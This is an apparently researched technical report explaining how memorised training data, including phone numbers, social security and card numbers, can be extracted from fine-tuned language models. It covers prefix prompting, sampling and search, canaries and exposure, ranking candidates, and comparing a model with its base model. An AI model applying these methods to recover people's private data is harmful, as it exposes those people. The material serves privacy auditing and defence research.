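# Extracting memorised training data from fine-tuned language models with prefixes and token-by-token decoding

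## How a fine-tuned model can repeat its training data

Training-data extraction means recovering text from a language model's training set by querying the model. For example, someone types the start of a sentence, and the model continues it with text from that set, such as an email address, a password or a line of somebody's medical history.

The problem is most pressing for fine-tuned models. Few organisations can afford to build a large language model from scratch. More often, a hospital or software company takes a base model that someone else has trained on a large part of the public web, and that is often free to download. It then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of its own texts, such as support tickets, internal emails or conversations with patients. Fine-tuning makes the model better at the organisation's own task, but it also puts private text into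 the training data of a model whose later users may be customers, or staff from another department, with no right to see that text.

### The probability of a string

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of them. Given a starting text, called the prefix, the model computes the probability of each token coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, software picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text.

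The probability of a whole string follows from the chain rule, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write as a product with one factor per token:

$$\Pr(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. As an invented example, a company's files might contain this note, with each digit of the code being one token: "The door code for the Larch Street office is 4719." A base model has no information that favours any digit, so it gives each a probability of about 0.1. The probability of the whole code is then about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, the same as for a random guess.

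The company then fine-tunes the model on the note. The training procedure computes the model's loss on the text, which is the negative logarithm of the product above, and adjusts the weights, the model's internal numbers, to lower it slightly. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the string's probability. If each digit has a probability of 0.9 after a few passes, the code has a probability of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the loss on those four tokens has dropped from 9.2 to 0.4. Anyone who gives the model the words before the code and lets it continue will then get the code about two times in three.

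The training loss does not distinguish between a door code and a rule of grammar. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorise which token came next after every prefix in the training set. Base models stay far from that optimum because their training sets are enormous, and their average loss on training text is nearly the same as on new text. A model can still have memorised a few passages, because the average can hide their very low loss. Many people overlooked this and concluded from the similar averages that large models hardly memorise at all.

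Fine-tuning removes much of the protection that a large training set gives against memorisation, because the fine-tuning set is small and the model often trains on it several times. In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that texts in the fine-tuning set nearly always gain more likelihood, relative to the base model, than other texts. In *AI Safety*, a study of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical reports, Savine (2024) links memorisation to low perplexity in the fine-tuned model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For the door code, it falls from 10 to about 1.1.

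Length matters a good deal here. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only about 0.005, so a long passage comes out whole only if nearly every token in it is close to certain. A four-digit code or a short password needs much less. (In practice software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because products of this kind soon become too small to handle.)

### Turning probabilities into text

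A language model produces a probability distribution over the next token. A decoding rule picks a token from this distribution at each step, and the choice of rule can determine whether a memorised string appears in the output.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it can miss a more likely string. Suppose that after some prefix the next token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation of A has probability 0.3, and the most likely continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and then A's most likely continuation, which gives a string with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The string that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high, but greedy decoding will never produce it. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the same prefix always gives the same output.

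Beam search keeps several unfinished strings at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step, extends both, compares 0.18 with 0.36 and returns the string that starts with B. It can still miss the right answer, because it discards all but the top few strings at each step. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, give the example of a date. "12/1" may look likelier than "12/3" when the date is half written, even though "12/31" would end up likelier than "12/11". If the search drops "12/3" at that point, it can no longer return "12/31".

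Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the toy example, it returns the B string in 36% of runs, the greedy string in 18%, and other strings in the rest. Operators usually adjust the probabilities before drawing. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities, so k = 1 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of A and B change from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.69 and 0.31, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A low temperature makes output more predictable, but in this example it also makes the B string rarer, even though that string is more probable than the greedy one.

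Something close to the toy example happens in a real model. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open research model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text and compared its output with the next 50. The true token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions but second at the 37th, where greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the text. With the true 37th token in place, every remaining true token ranked first, and top-k sampling had a 16.2% chance per query of reproducing the whole passage.

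### How repeated queries add up

A user who fails once can ask again. If a string appears with probability q in a single query, then n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and at least one of them hits with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a model produces a string with probability q per query, the string appears at least once in n queries with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Even a string with a q of 0.05 has a 64% chance of appearing in 20 queries and a 95% chance in 59. Hayes and colleagues base their measure on this formula. They call a training text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n queries produce it at least once with a probability of p or more. The model's token probabilities give q in one pass, so applying the measure doesn't require running the n queries. The researchers checked this calculation on 250 Wikipedia texts by generating 1,000 continuations for each,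 and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

Greedy decoding can miss much of the training text that a model is able to reproduce. One test used 10,000 messages from the Enron corpus, a collection of internal emails from a collapsed energy company that is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the messages from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while sampling with no limit on queries extracted 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under repeated sampling. These percentages do not carry over to fine-tuned models, because the messages were in the original training data and not in a fine-tuning set. However, the gap between one deterministic answer and many random ones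 does not depend on which stage of training the text came from.

The greedy rate can overstate the risk from an ordinary user, who sends few queries. In the same data, the sampled rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 queries per text, if a text counts as extracted when the user has an even chance of drawing it. If the user must be nearly certain to draw it, this takes more than 169 queries. A cap on queries therefore reduces leakage, but it helps less with secrets that a thief can test. Someone who draws twenty candidate card numbers, one of them real, can find out elsewhere which one works.

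With very many draws, a model might also produce a string by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. They used a low threshold, counting an email as extracted if the queries had at least a 10% chance of producing the target string. The extraction rate for unseen emails stayed at practically zero up to 50,000 queries and below 1% beyond that, compared with more than 5% for the training emails. Luck therefore explains very little when the passage is 50 tokens long. But a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so a few thousand guesses will find it quite often without any memorisation.

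### What the attacker can see

Some attackers have only a chat window and see the model's text, while others have a programming interface that also returns the probabilities behind the text. This difference matters a great deal in practice. If the door code has a probability of 0.001, for example, an attacker who sees only text needs about a thousand queries to see it once, and even then has no sign that it is the right code. An attacker who has the probabilities can put any candidate code after the prefix and read its probability.

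*Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models* (Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes black-box from gray-box access, and this report uses those terms. A black-box attacker sends text and sees only the text that comes back. A gray-box attacker also sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, but not its weights. The paper's gray-box attacker can query the base model as well. This is a separate advantage, so this report mentions it wherever an attack depends on it.

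Much of the literature uses the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. For Carlini and colleagues, a black-box attacker can compute the probability of any string. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) use "black-box" for access to an interface that returns the entire next-token distribution. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks, does the same. In *Pandora's White-Box*, black-box access includes the model's loss on any text, which is another form of the text's probability, and "gray-box" refers to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Furukawa and Oprea use the clearer terms "logit access" and "output access" instead.

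| Work | Its own term | What the attacker gets | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and colleagues | black-box | generated text | black-box |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | gray-box | token probabilities, and the base model | gray-box, with base model |
| Carlini and colleagues | black-box | probability of any string | gray-box |
| Lukas and colleagues | black-box | full next-token distribution | gray-box |
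| Batan Arachchige and colleagues | black-box | full next-token distribution | gray-box |
| Wang and colleagues | black-box | generated text and loss | gray-box |
| Furukawa and Oprea | logit access | token probabilities | gray-box |

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A black-box attacker can query the system but has little or no other knowledge of it. This definition leaves open whether the attacker sees the model's confidence, since NIST allows that a query may return only a label or may include the confidence as well.

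The access a paper describes can differ from the access its attack needs. Wang and colleagues write that strong extraction from fine-tuned models is possible "with only black-box access". But their method ranks candidate texts by comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's, and someone using a chat window cannot see either loss. Batan Arachchige and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the full probability distribution, but their attack sampled continuations and searched them for secrets, which an attacker without the probabilities could also do.

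### What counts as success

Suppose that a clinic fine-tunes a model on records that contain the phone numbers of two patients, Ana Holt and Ben Reyes. A tester enters the true opening of Holt's record, and the model continues it word for word. An attacker who has never seen a record enters a general prompt about appointments, and the model outputs Reyes's number. Another attacker asks for Holt's number and gets Reyes's. Published extraction rates count these outcomes differently, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

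The usual laboratory test, called discoverable extraction, gives the model a prefix from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. This suits a developer who holds the training data and wants to know what the model has retained. Using the test to simulate an attack assumes a lot, since the attacker must already have the words that lead up to the secret. Wang and colleagues therefore test prefixes of only two, four or eight tokens as well as the usual 50. The short prefixes represent an attacker who knows, for instance, only the name at the top of a medical record.

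Most such tests count only exact matches. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that this misses much of the leakage. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation with probability 0.14, although greedy decoding fails to find it. Including two slightly altered versions raises the probability to at least 0.36. Adding up the probabilities of all near copies is impossible, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens. Their method uses beam search to find the most likely variants and adds up only their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the true risk. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, this raised the measured share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Near copies matter much less for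 a password or a date of birth, where one wrong token spoils the result, than for prose, where they disclose almost everything.

Counting every secret that comes out, whoever it belongs to, is closer to what a thief looking for valid credentials would care about. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report the share of sensitive items in the training set that appeared exactly in the output. For one of their models, it was 13.64% of email addresses and 19.23% of port numbers, which identify services on a networked computer. The email figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because an email address seldom appears by chance, while a model could output port 80, the standard port for web traffic, without having seen any of the private reports. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the secrets themselves, and they often use a score called exposure, which ranks a planted string against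 all others of the same form.

Recovering the secret of a named person is the hardest of these tasks. If the attacker asks for Holt's number and gets Reyes's, the attempt has failed. Furukawa and Oprea call this targeted reconstruction and score it by how often the right string is among the attacker's top 5, 25 or 50 candidates. Lukas and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker starts with. "Extraction" needs no knowledge of the data, "reconstruction" fills a gap in a known sentence, and "inference" picks the missing item from a list of candidates, such as London or Liverpool for a town of residence. Random guessing from a list of two succeeds half the time, so a high inference score may be weaker evidence of memorisation than a low reconstruction score.

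All these tests rely on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start from masked text and can fill in any position, so text after a gap helps them as much as text before it. The arithmetic of repeated queries still works for these models, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to them. But testing with prefixes alone underestimates how much they leak. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two such models on Enron emails and supplied the full text around each missing item. They recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as with prefixes.

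### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a defence against extraction that comes with a mathematical guarantee, which training methods obtain by adding noise. Adding or removing one record in the training data can change the probability of any outcome of training only within a stated bound, so an attacker learns little from the model that depends on that record. Epsilon (ε) sets the bound. Apart from a small allowance called delta, no outcome becomes more than e^ε times as likely, which is a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

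A differential privacy guarantee covers only the unit that the developer chose to count as one record, which may be a single message or everything that one user contributed. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a home address that circulates in the emails of a group of people. Removing any one person's messages leaves the address in everybody else's, so a model that meets the guarantee for each person may still leak the address.

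## The first experiments: planted secrets and GPT-2

The attacks on fine-tuned models grew out of experiments on simpler models. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. The model predicted one character at a time and had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole collection. They stopped training when the model's loss on unseen text was lowest. When they then typed the sentence up to and including the first few digits of the number, the model supplied the rest.

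### Canaries and exposure

Researchers call a planted secret a canary, after the birds miners carried to detect gas. A tester makes one by filling the gap in a sentence such as "The random number is ____" with random digits. Nothing else in the training data can help a model predict those digits, so if the model assigns them an unusually high probability, it must have learned them from the planted sentence.

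The tester judges whether the probability is unusually high by comparing it with the probabilities of the same sentence with other digits in the gap. The canary's rank is its position when all the candidates are sorted from most to least probable. In one test, a nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion candidates, and most of the candidates ranked just below it differed from it in only one or two digits.

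Exposure converts the rank into bits. If R is the set of all candidates, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

An attacker without the model needs |R|/2 guesses on average to find the canary, while one who works down the model's ranking needs as many guesses as the canary's rank. Exposure is one plus the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second.

A four-digit door code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.29, so the true code has an exposure of 13.29 bits if it ranks first. Exposure drops by one bit each time the rank doubles. At rank 100 it is 6.64 bits, because log₂ 100 is half of log₂ 10,000. At rank 5,000, about the average rank for a code the model has never seen, it is 1 bit, and at rank 10,000 it is 0.

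The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so scores are comparable only between secrets of the same form. An exposure of 13 puts a door code almost certainly at the top of the list, but a nine-digit number with the same score has about 120,000 candidates ranked above it.

Ranking every candidate takes too long when there are billions of them. Carlini and colleagues computed the probabilities of a random sample, fitted a bell-shaped curve to their logarithms and used it to estimate how many candidates were more probable than the canary. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the true maximum when the canary is far more probable than anything in the sample.

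The researchers used this score to track memorisation during training. On a tenth of the news collection, the canary had an exposure of 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In another run, exposure peaked on the tenth pass, just when the loss on unseen text was lowest, and did not rise again as the model began to overfit, so stopping early doesn't prevent memorisation. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no measurable effect on exposure. Training with differential privacy reduced a canary's exposure from 31 to below 4 at every setting the researchers tried, including an epsilon of a billion, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee. The most accurate of these private models had a loss on unseen text less than 10% higher than the ordinary model's.

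A very large training set also dilutes a canary. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, learned from billions of word sequences written by millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in its training data, each appearing between one and 10,000 times. The rarest had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, too little for extraction. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand documents dilutes a canary far less.

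A highly ranked secret may still not appear in the model's output. In the test with the nine-digit number, the canary started with a 2, but the most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the start of the sentence would have missed the top-ranked string. Jayaraman and colleagues later found that exposure did not predict leakage from a Smart Reply model. Researchers still use canaries, for example in a 2026 comparison of secrets in questions with secrets in answers.

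### Searching for the likeliest string

Carlini and colleagues also built a search that finds the top-ranked string without trying every candidate. It treats the candidates as a tree, in which each branch adds one token to an unfinished string. A string's score is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the complete string with the lowest score is the most probable one. The search always extends the lowest-scoring unfinished string, wherever it is in the tree.

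The earlier example with tokens A and B shows why this search works where greedy decoding fails. A has a probability of 0.6, which gives it a total of 0.74 bits, while B has a probability of 0.4 and a total of 1.32 bits. The search extends A first, but A's best continuation brings its total to 2.47. B now has the lowest total, so the search extends it next, and its best continuation brings its total to only 1.47. That string is complete and has a lower total than everything else on the list, so the search stops. Adding tokens can't lower a string's total, so no string left on the list can turn out to be more probable, a guarantee that beam search doesn't give.

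For a nine-digit canary that the model had fully memorised, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The researchers sped it up further by extending many strings at once. This version doesn't guarantee the best answer, so they ran it for twice as long as it took to find a first complete string. Exposure also predicted which canaries the search would recover. With about a billion candidates, for which the maximum exposure is 30, the search always recovered canaries with an estimated exposure above 33 and never recovered those below 31.

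Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails to test secrets that nobody had planted, because employees had sent each other credit card and social security numbers. They sorted the messages by sender and trained a separate model for each person who had sent at least one such number. These people's messages contained ten secrets in all. The search recovered three (two credit card numbers and one social security number) within a few hours.

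Some of the other seven ranked near the top. One social security number had an estimated exposure of 22, which would put it at about rank 240 among a billion possible numbers. A thief who can check numbers elsewhere could try all 240. These estimates are rough. The search returned one of the recovered card numbers as the most likely, but its estimated exposure of 48 would put it at about rank 36 among the 10¹⁶ possible card numbers.

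This is a gray-box attack, because the search reads the probability of every token. The attacker must also know what form the secret takes.

### Generating and ranking text from GPT-2

In their GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues looked for any memorised text, without knowing its form. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The pages were public, which limited the harm the experiment could do, but OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers could not use it to design their attack.

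The attacker generates many texts and then ranks them by how likely they are to be memorised. In a first attempt, the researchers generated 200,000 texts without a prefix and looked at those with the lowest perplexity. They found software licences and the user guidelines of a streaming site, which probably appeared in the training data many times. They also found a lot of text that just repeated one phrase. GPT-2 gives such text a high probability whether or not it was in the training data.

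A better ranking favours text that is more probable than expected. The compression program zlib helps rule out text that is predictable only because it is repetitive. Such text compresses well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can hardly shrink is worth checking. Other rankings compared a text's perplexity under the largest GPT-2 with its perplexity under a smaller version, or with the perplexity of the same text in lower case. Another used the lowest perplexity over any 50 tokens, in case a memorised passage was surrounded by new text.

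The researchers also generated the texts in three ways, producing 200,000 texts of 256 tokens with each. The first used no prompt, the second used a high temperature that fell over the first few tokens, and the third used short snippets of web pages as prompts. For each of the 18 combinations of generation and ranking, they picked 100 texts from the top 1,000, which gave 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for each candidate and asked OpenAI to check the matches against the training data. The table gives the number of memorised texts per 100 candidates.

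| Ranking | No prefix | No prefix, falling temperature | Web snippet as prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

GPT-2 had memorised 604 different candidates, or 33.5%. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half for private people and half for businesses. These groups may overlap, so at most 78 of the 604, or 13%, contained personal data of these kinds. The rest was mostly news, log files, licences, forum posts and the like.

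The study is well known for recovering text that appeared in only one training document. It defines a string as k-eidetic memorised if the model can produce it and at most k training documents contain it. But a single document can repeat a string many times. The paper lists nine random strings that each came from one document, and each occurred at least ten times in that document.

Extracted text can also combine memorised details into false claims that were not in the training data. In one output, GPT-2 described a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the murderer.

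The count of 604 was a lower bound, since the researchers checked only 1,800 of their 600,000 texts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual check with an automatic search through nine terabytes of web text. They generated a billion tokens from GPT-2 and found 165,628 different 50-token strings that also appeared in the web text. This figure isn't directly comparable with 604, because Nasr and colleagues generated more than six times as much text and a long passage contains many 50-token strings. Even so, they concluded that the original attack had worked much better than anyone could confirm by hand.

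Nasr and colleagues also tested how much an attacker can extract without the true prefixes. Earlier work had identified passages in the public training data of GPT-Neo, an open six-billion-parameter model, that greedy decoding reproduces from their true prefix. They instead prompted the model with random snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. They recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages, just over a third, so the usual laboratory test, which supplies the true prefixes, overstates what an attacker without them can extract. The test also missed 618 passages that they recovered, which they attributed to its reliance on greedy decoding.

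### Model size, repetition and prefix length

In early experiments with GPT-2, repetition, model size and the choice of prefix all appeared to affect how easily text could be extracted. One training document contained a list of Reddit links, some of them repeated many times. When Carlini and colleagues prompted the largest GPT-2 with the beginning of a link, it produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium version produced about half of these and the smallest none. Given the prefix "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding, but given "pi is 3.14159" it produced 799.

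*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured all three effects on GPT-Neo models of four sizes, from 125 million to six billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public dataset. The researchers drew about 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted a success if greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly. They included extra heavily repeated text because a random sample would contain little of it.

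A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sequences. The share reproduced rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added nearly six points. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the researchers tested whether that could explain the result by giving the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

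Longer prefixes helped about as much. The six-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450 tokens, a gain of about ten percentage points for each doubling of the prefix. An attacker seldom has 450 tokens of a private document, so some memorised text can't be extracted in practice, and an auditor who tests only short prefixes will also miss it.

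The success rate also rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, which ranged from two to about 900. Text that occurred only a few times was extracted in rare cases.

The percentages are high partly because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token sequences, compared with 4% for the smallest. After discounting text that GPT-2 could also predict, the researchers estimated that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from the largest model.

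The slopes were different for other models. Larger versions of T5, a Google model that learns to fill in missing words, also memorised more than smaller ones, but T5 memorised much less overall. It reproduced 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The effect of repetition was also irregular, partly because some of the most easily predicted sequences were mainly blank space. Meta's OPT models showed similar but far weaker trends. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but had been selected and deduplicated differently, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered.

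Removing duplicates from the training data cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for text repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data. It did not help for text repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because the clean-up missed some near copies.

Later work has moved from the yes-or-no test behind these figures to Hayes and colleagues' probabilistic measure. For example, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

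### How much ranking adds

Ranking made a large difference with GPT-2. Without a prefix, ranking by perplexity alone found 9 memorised texts per 100 candidates, and ranking by comparison with zlib found 59. But ranking adds very little in a targeted attack, where the attacker already has the prefix and wants only the right continuation.

In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared ways of generating and ranking continuations from a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 50-token prefixes from passages that occurred only once in the Pile. Ranking the continuations by probability gave the right one for 37.0% of prefixes. Most other rankings, including one based on zlib compression, were right for between 36.6% and 37.1%. A ranking that gave extra credit for tokens with very high probability reached 40.6%. Changing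 how the model generated the continuations raised the rate to 49.4%.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, December 2025) repeated the comparison with newer ranking methods from research on membership inference, which tries to judge whether a given text was in the training data. The researchers generated 20 continuations for each of 15,000 prefixes and ranked them in eleven ways. Plain likelihood picked the right continuation for 49.0% of prefixes. The best method reached 49.2%, or about 30 more passages. The method that had done best for Yu and colleagues lost its earlier advantage, scoring 48.7%, the same as the zlib comparison. The lower-case comparison fell to 42.1%. Across eight models with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters, no method beat plain likelihood by more than half a percentage point.

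The difference from GPT-2 probably arises because the GPT-2 attack compared unrelated texts, while every candidate in a targeted attack continues the same prefix. Among unrelated texts, a software licence or a repeated phrase can have a low perplexity for reasons unrelated to rare, memorised data. Candidates that share a prefix have directly comparable probabilities, so a second measure has much less to correct.

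Membership inference was more useful for judging whether a top-ranked continuation was correct. About half were wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues measured how well each method separated the two groups with AUROC, the chance that a correct continuation scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Likelihood alone reached 83.3%. The best method, which compares a continuation's probability with and without its prefix, reached 87.5%. With a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong continuations, likelihood keeps 39.4% of the correct ones and the best method keeps 44.8%.

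These scores are high for membership inference. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained thousands of models with up to a billion parameters, and even strong attacks scored below 70% on a similar scale under practical training conditions. It also found no simple relationship between how easily an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data and how easily the attacker can extract it. Judging a continuation the model has produced from a known prefix is a narrower task than membership inference in general.

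Al Sahili and colleagues then tested fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on Enron emails. These included 2,000 emails with phone numbers, each appearing between one and five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and used greedy decoding. The table shows the share of phone numbers each model reproduced exactly, by how many copies of the email were in the fine-tuning set.

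| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

GPT-2 had needed dozens of copies to memorise a link, but here one copy was often enough. A phone number is much shorter than a 50-token passage, and the models were fine-tuned on each copy three times. Some numbers may also have appeared in other emails by the same person.

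Likelihood again separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as any other score, with an AUROC of 90.6% for Llama and 91.3% for Qwen. The best method on GPT-Neo was slightly better on Qwen, at 92.7%, but worse on Llama, at 87.1%. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities therefore gains little from a more elaborate score. However, the Enron emails are public and the base models may have been trained on some of these numbers, so a high probability in the fine-tuned model is not enough to establish when in training the model memorised a number.

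## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An attacker who can query both a fine-tuned model and its base model, which is often public, can compare the probability each assigns to a piece of text. Text that fine-tuning made more likely is a clue to what the private data contained. With this comparison, the attacker can often tell whether a phone number was in the fine-tuning data or whether the base model had already memorised it.

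Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a public model on its patients' records, and an attacker wants to know where Ana Holt used to live. After the words "Ana Holt moved here from", the base model gives London a probability of 0.30, because many people come from London. Fine-tuning raises it to 0.31. The probability of Truro, a small city in Cornwall, rises from 0.001 to 0.15. An attacker who sees only the fine-tuned model would pick London, which is still about twice as likely as Truro. But fine-tuning barely changed London's probability and made Truro 150 times as likely, probably because the clinic's records mention Truro.

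There are several ways to measure the change, and they can give conflicting results. The table adds a third city, Ely, to which the base model assigned a probability close to zero.

| City | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Truro | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.149 | 150 | 0.27 |
| Ely | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.54 |

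London has the highest raw probability, Truro the largest difference and Ely the largest ratio. The ratio can become huge when the base probability is tiny, so it is good at finding rare words but also picks up meaningless fluctuations among them. The difference avoids this problem but can favour common words. A city that went from 0.30 to 0.50 would have a larger difference than Truro, although its ratio is only 1.7. The last column divides the fine-tuned model's loss (its negative log-probability) by the base model's. A low value means the loss has dropped a lot, and Truro has the lowest.

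### The snapshot attack

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that uses this comparison. The attacker wants to find text that is in the training set of only one of two versions of a model, which the paper calls snapshots. The attacker can query both snapshots and read the full next-token distribution of each. This is gray-box access with the base model. An attacker can have this access when a company fine-tunes a public model on its own emails, when a phone keyboard gets an updated model, or when a developer retrains a model without one user's data.

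The attack gives each phrase a differential score, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of its tokens. If p is the probability under the earlier model and p′ the probability under the later one, then

$$\text{DS}(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, p'(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) - p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) \,\right]$$

A five-token phrase can score at most 5. A relative version divides each term by the earlier probability, so each term becomes the ratio of the new probability to the earlier one, minus one. The researchers found this version less sensitive to random differences between models that start training from different weights.

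To find high-scoring phrases, the attacker runs a beam search that keeps the unfinished phrases with the highest differential score instead of the highest probability. The search doesn't require a prefix or any idea of what the private text is about. A variant divides the possible first words into groups and searches each group separately, because otherwise most of the results begin the same way.

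The experiments used three public collections: the Penn Treebank (about 900,000 tokens), Reddit comments (20 million) and Wikipedia articles (103 million). The models were small recurrent networks, an older design, plus one small transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one set of tests, the researchers took a grammatical five-word phrase absent from the original data, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", and trained a second model on the data with one or more copies of the phrase added. For most combinations of phrase and number of copies, the planted phrase scored higher than anything else the search found. The table gives the scores for the recurrent network trained on Reddit comments.

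| Words in the planted phrase | 5 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare | 2.83 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| Rare at the start, common at the end | 0.42 | 3.66 | 3.98 |
| Mixed | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.92 |
| Common at the start, rare at the end | 0.74 | 1.59 | 2.89 |

The first word adds almost nothing to the score because no context comes before it, so the practical maximum is about 4. Five copies of a phrase made of rare words were enough for a score of 2.83, although they made up only about one token in a million. Phrases that start with common words are harder to find because a few extra occurrences hardly change the model's predictions for a common word, so the search may drop the phrase before it reaches the rare words.

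Fine-tuning exposed the planted phrases more than retraining from scratch. With 50 copies of the mixed phrase, the score was about 3.0 after retraining and between 3.3 and 3.6 after fine-tuning. Another round of training on public text reduced the score to 0.26, so an attacker who gets only the final model and the original base model learns much less.

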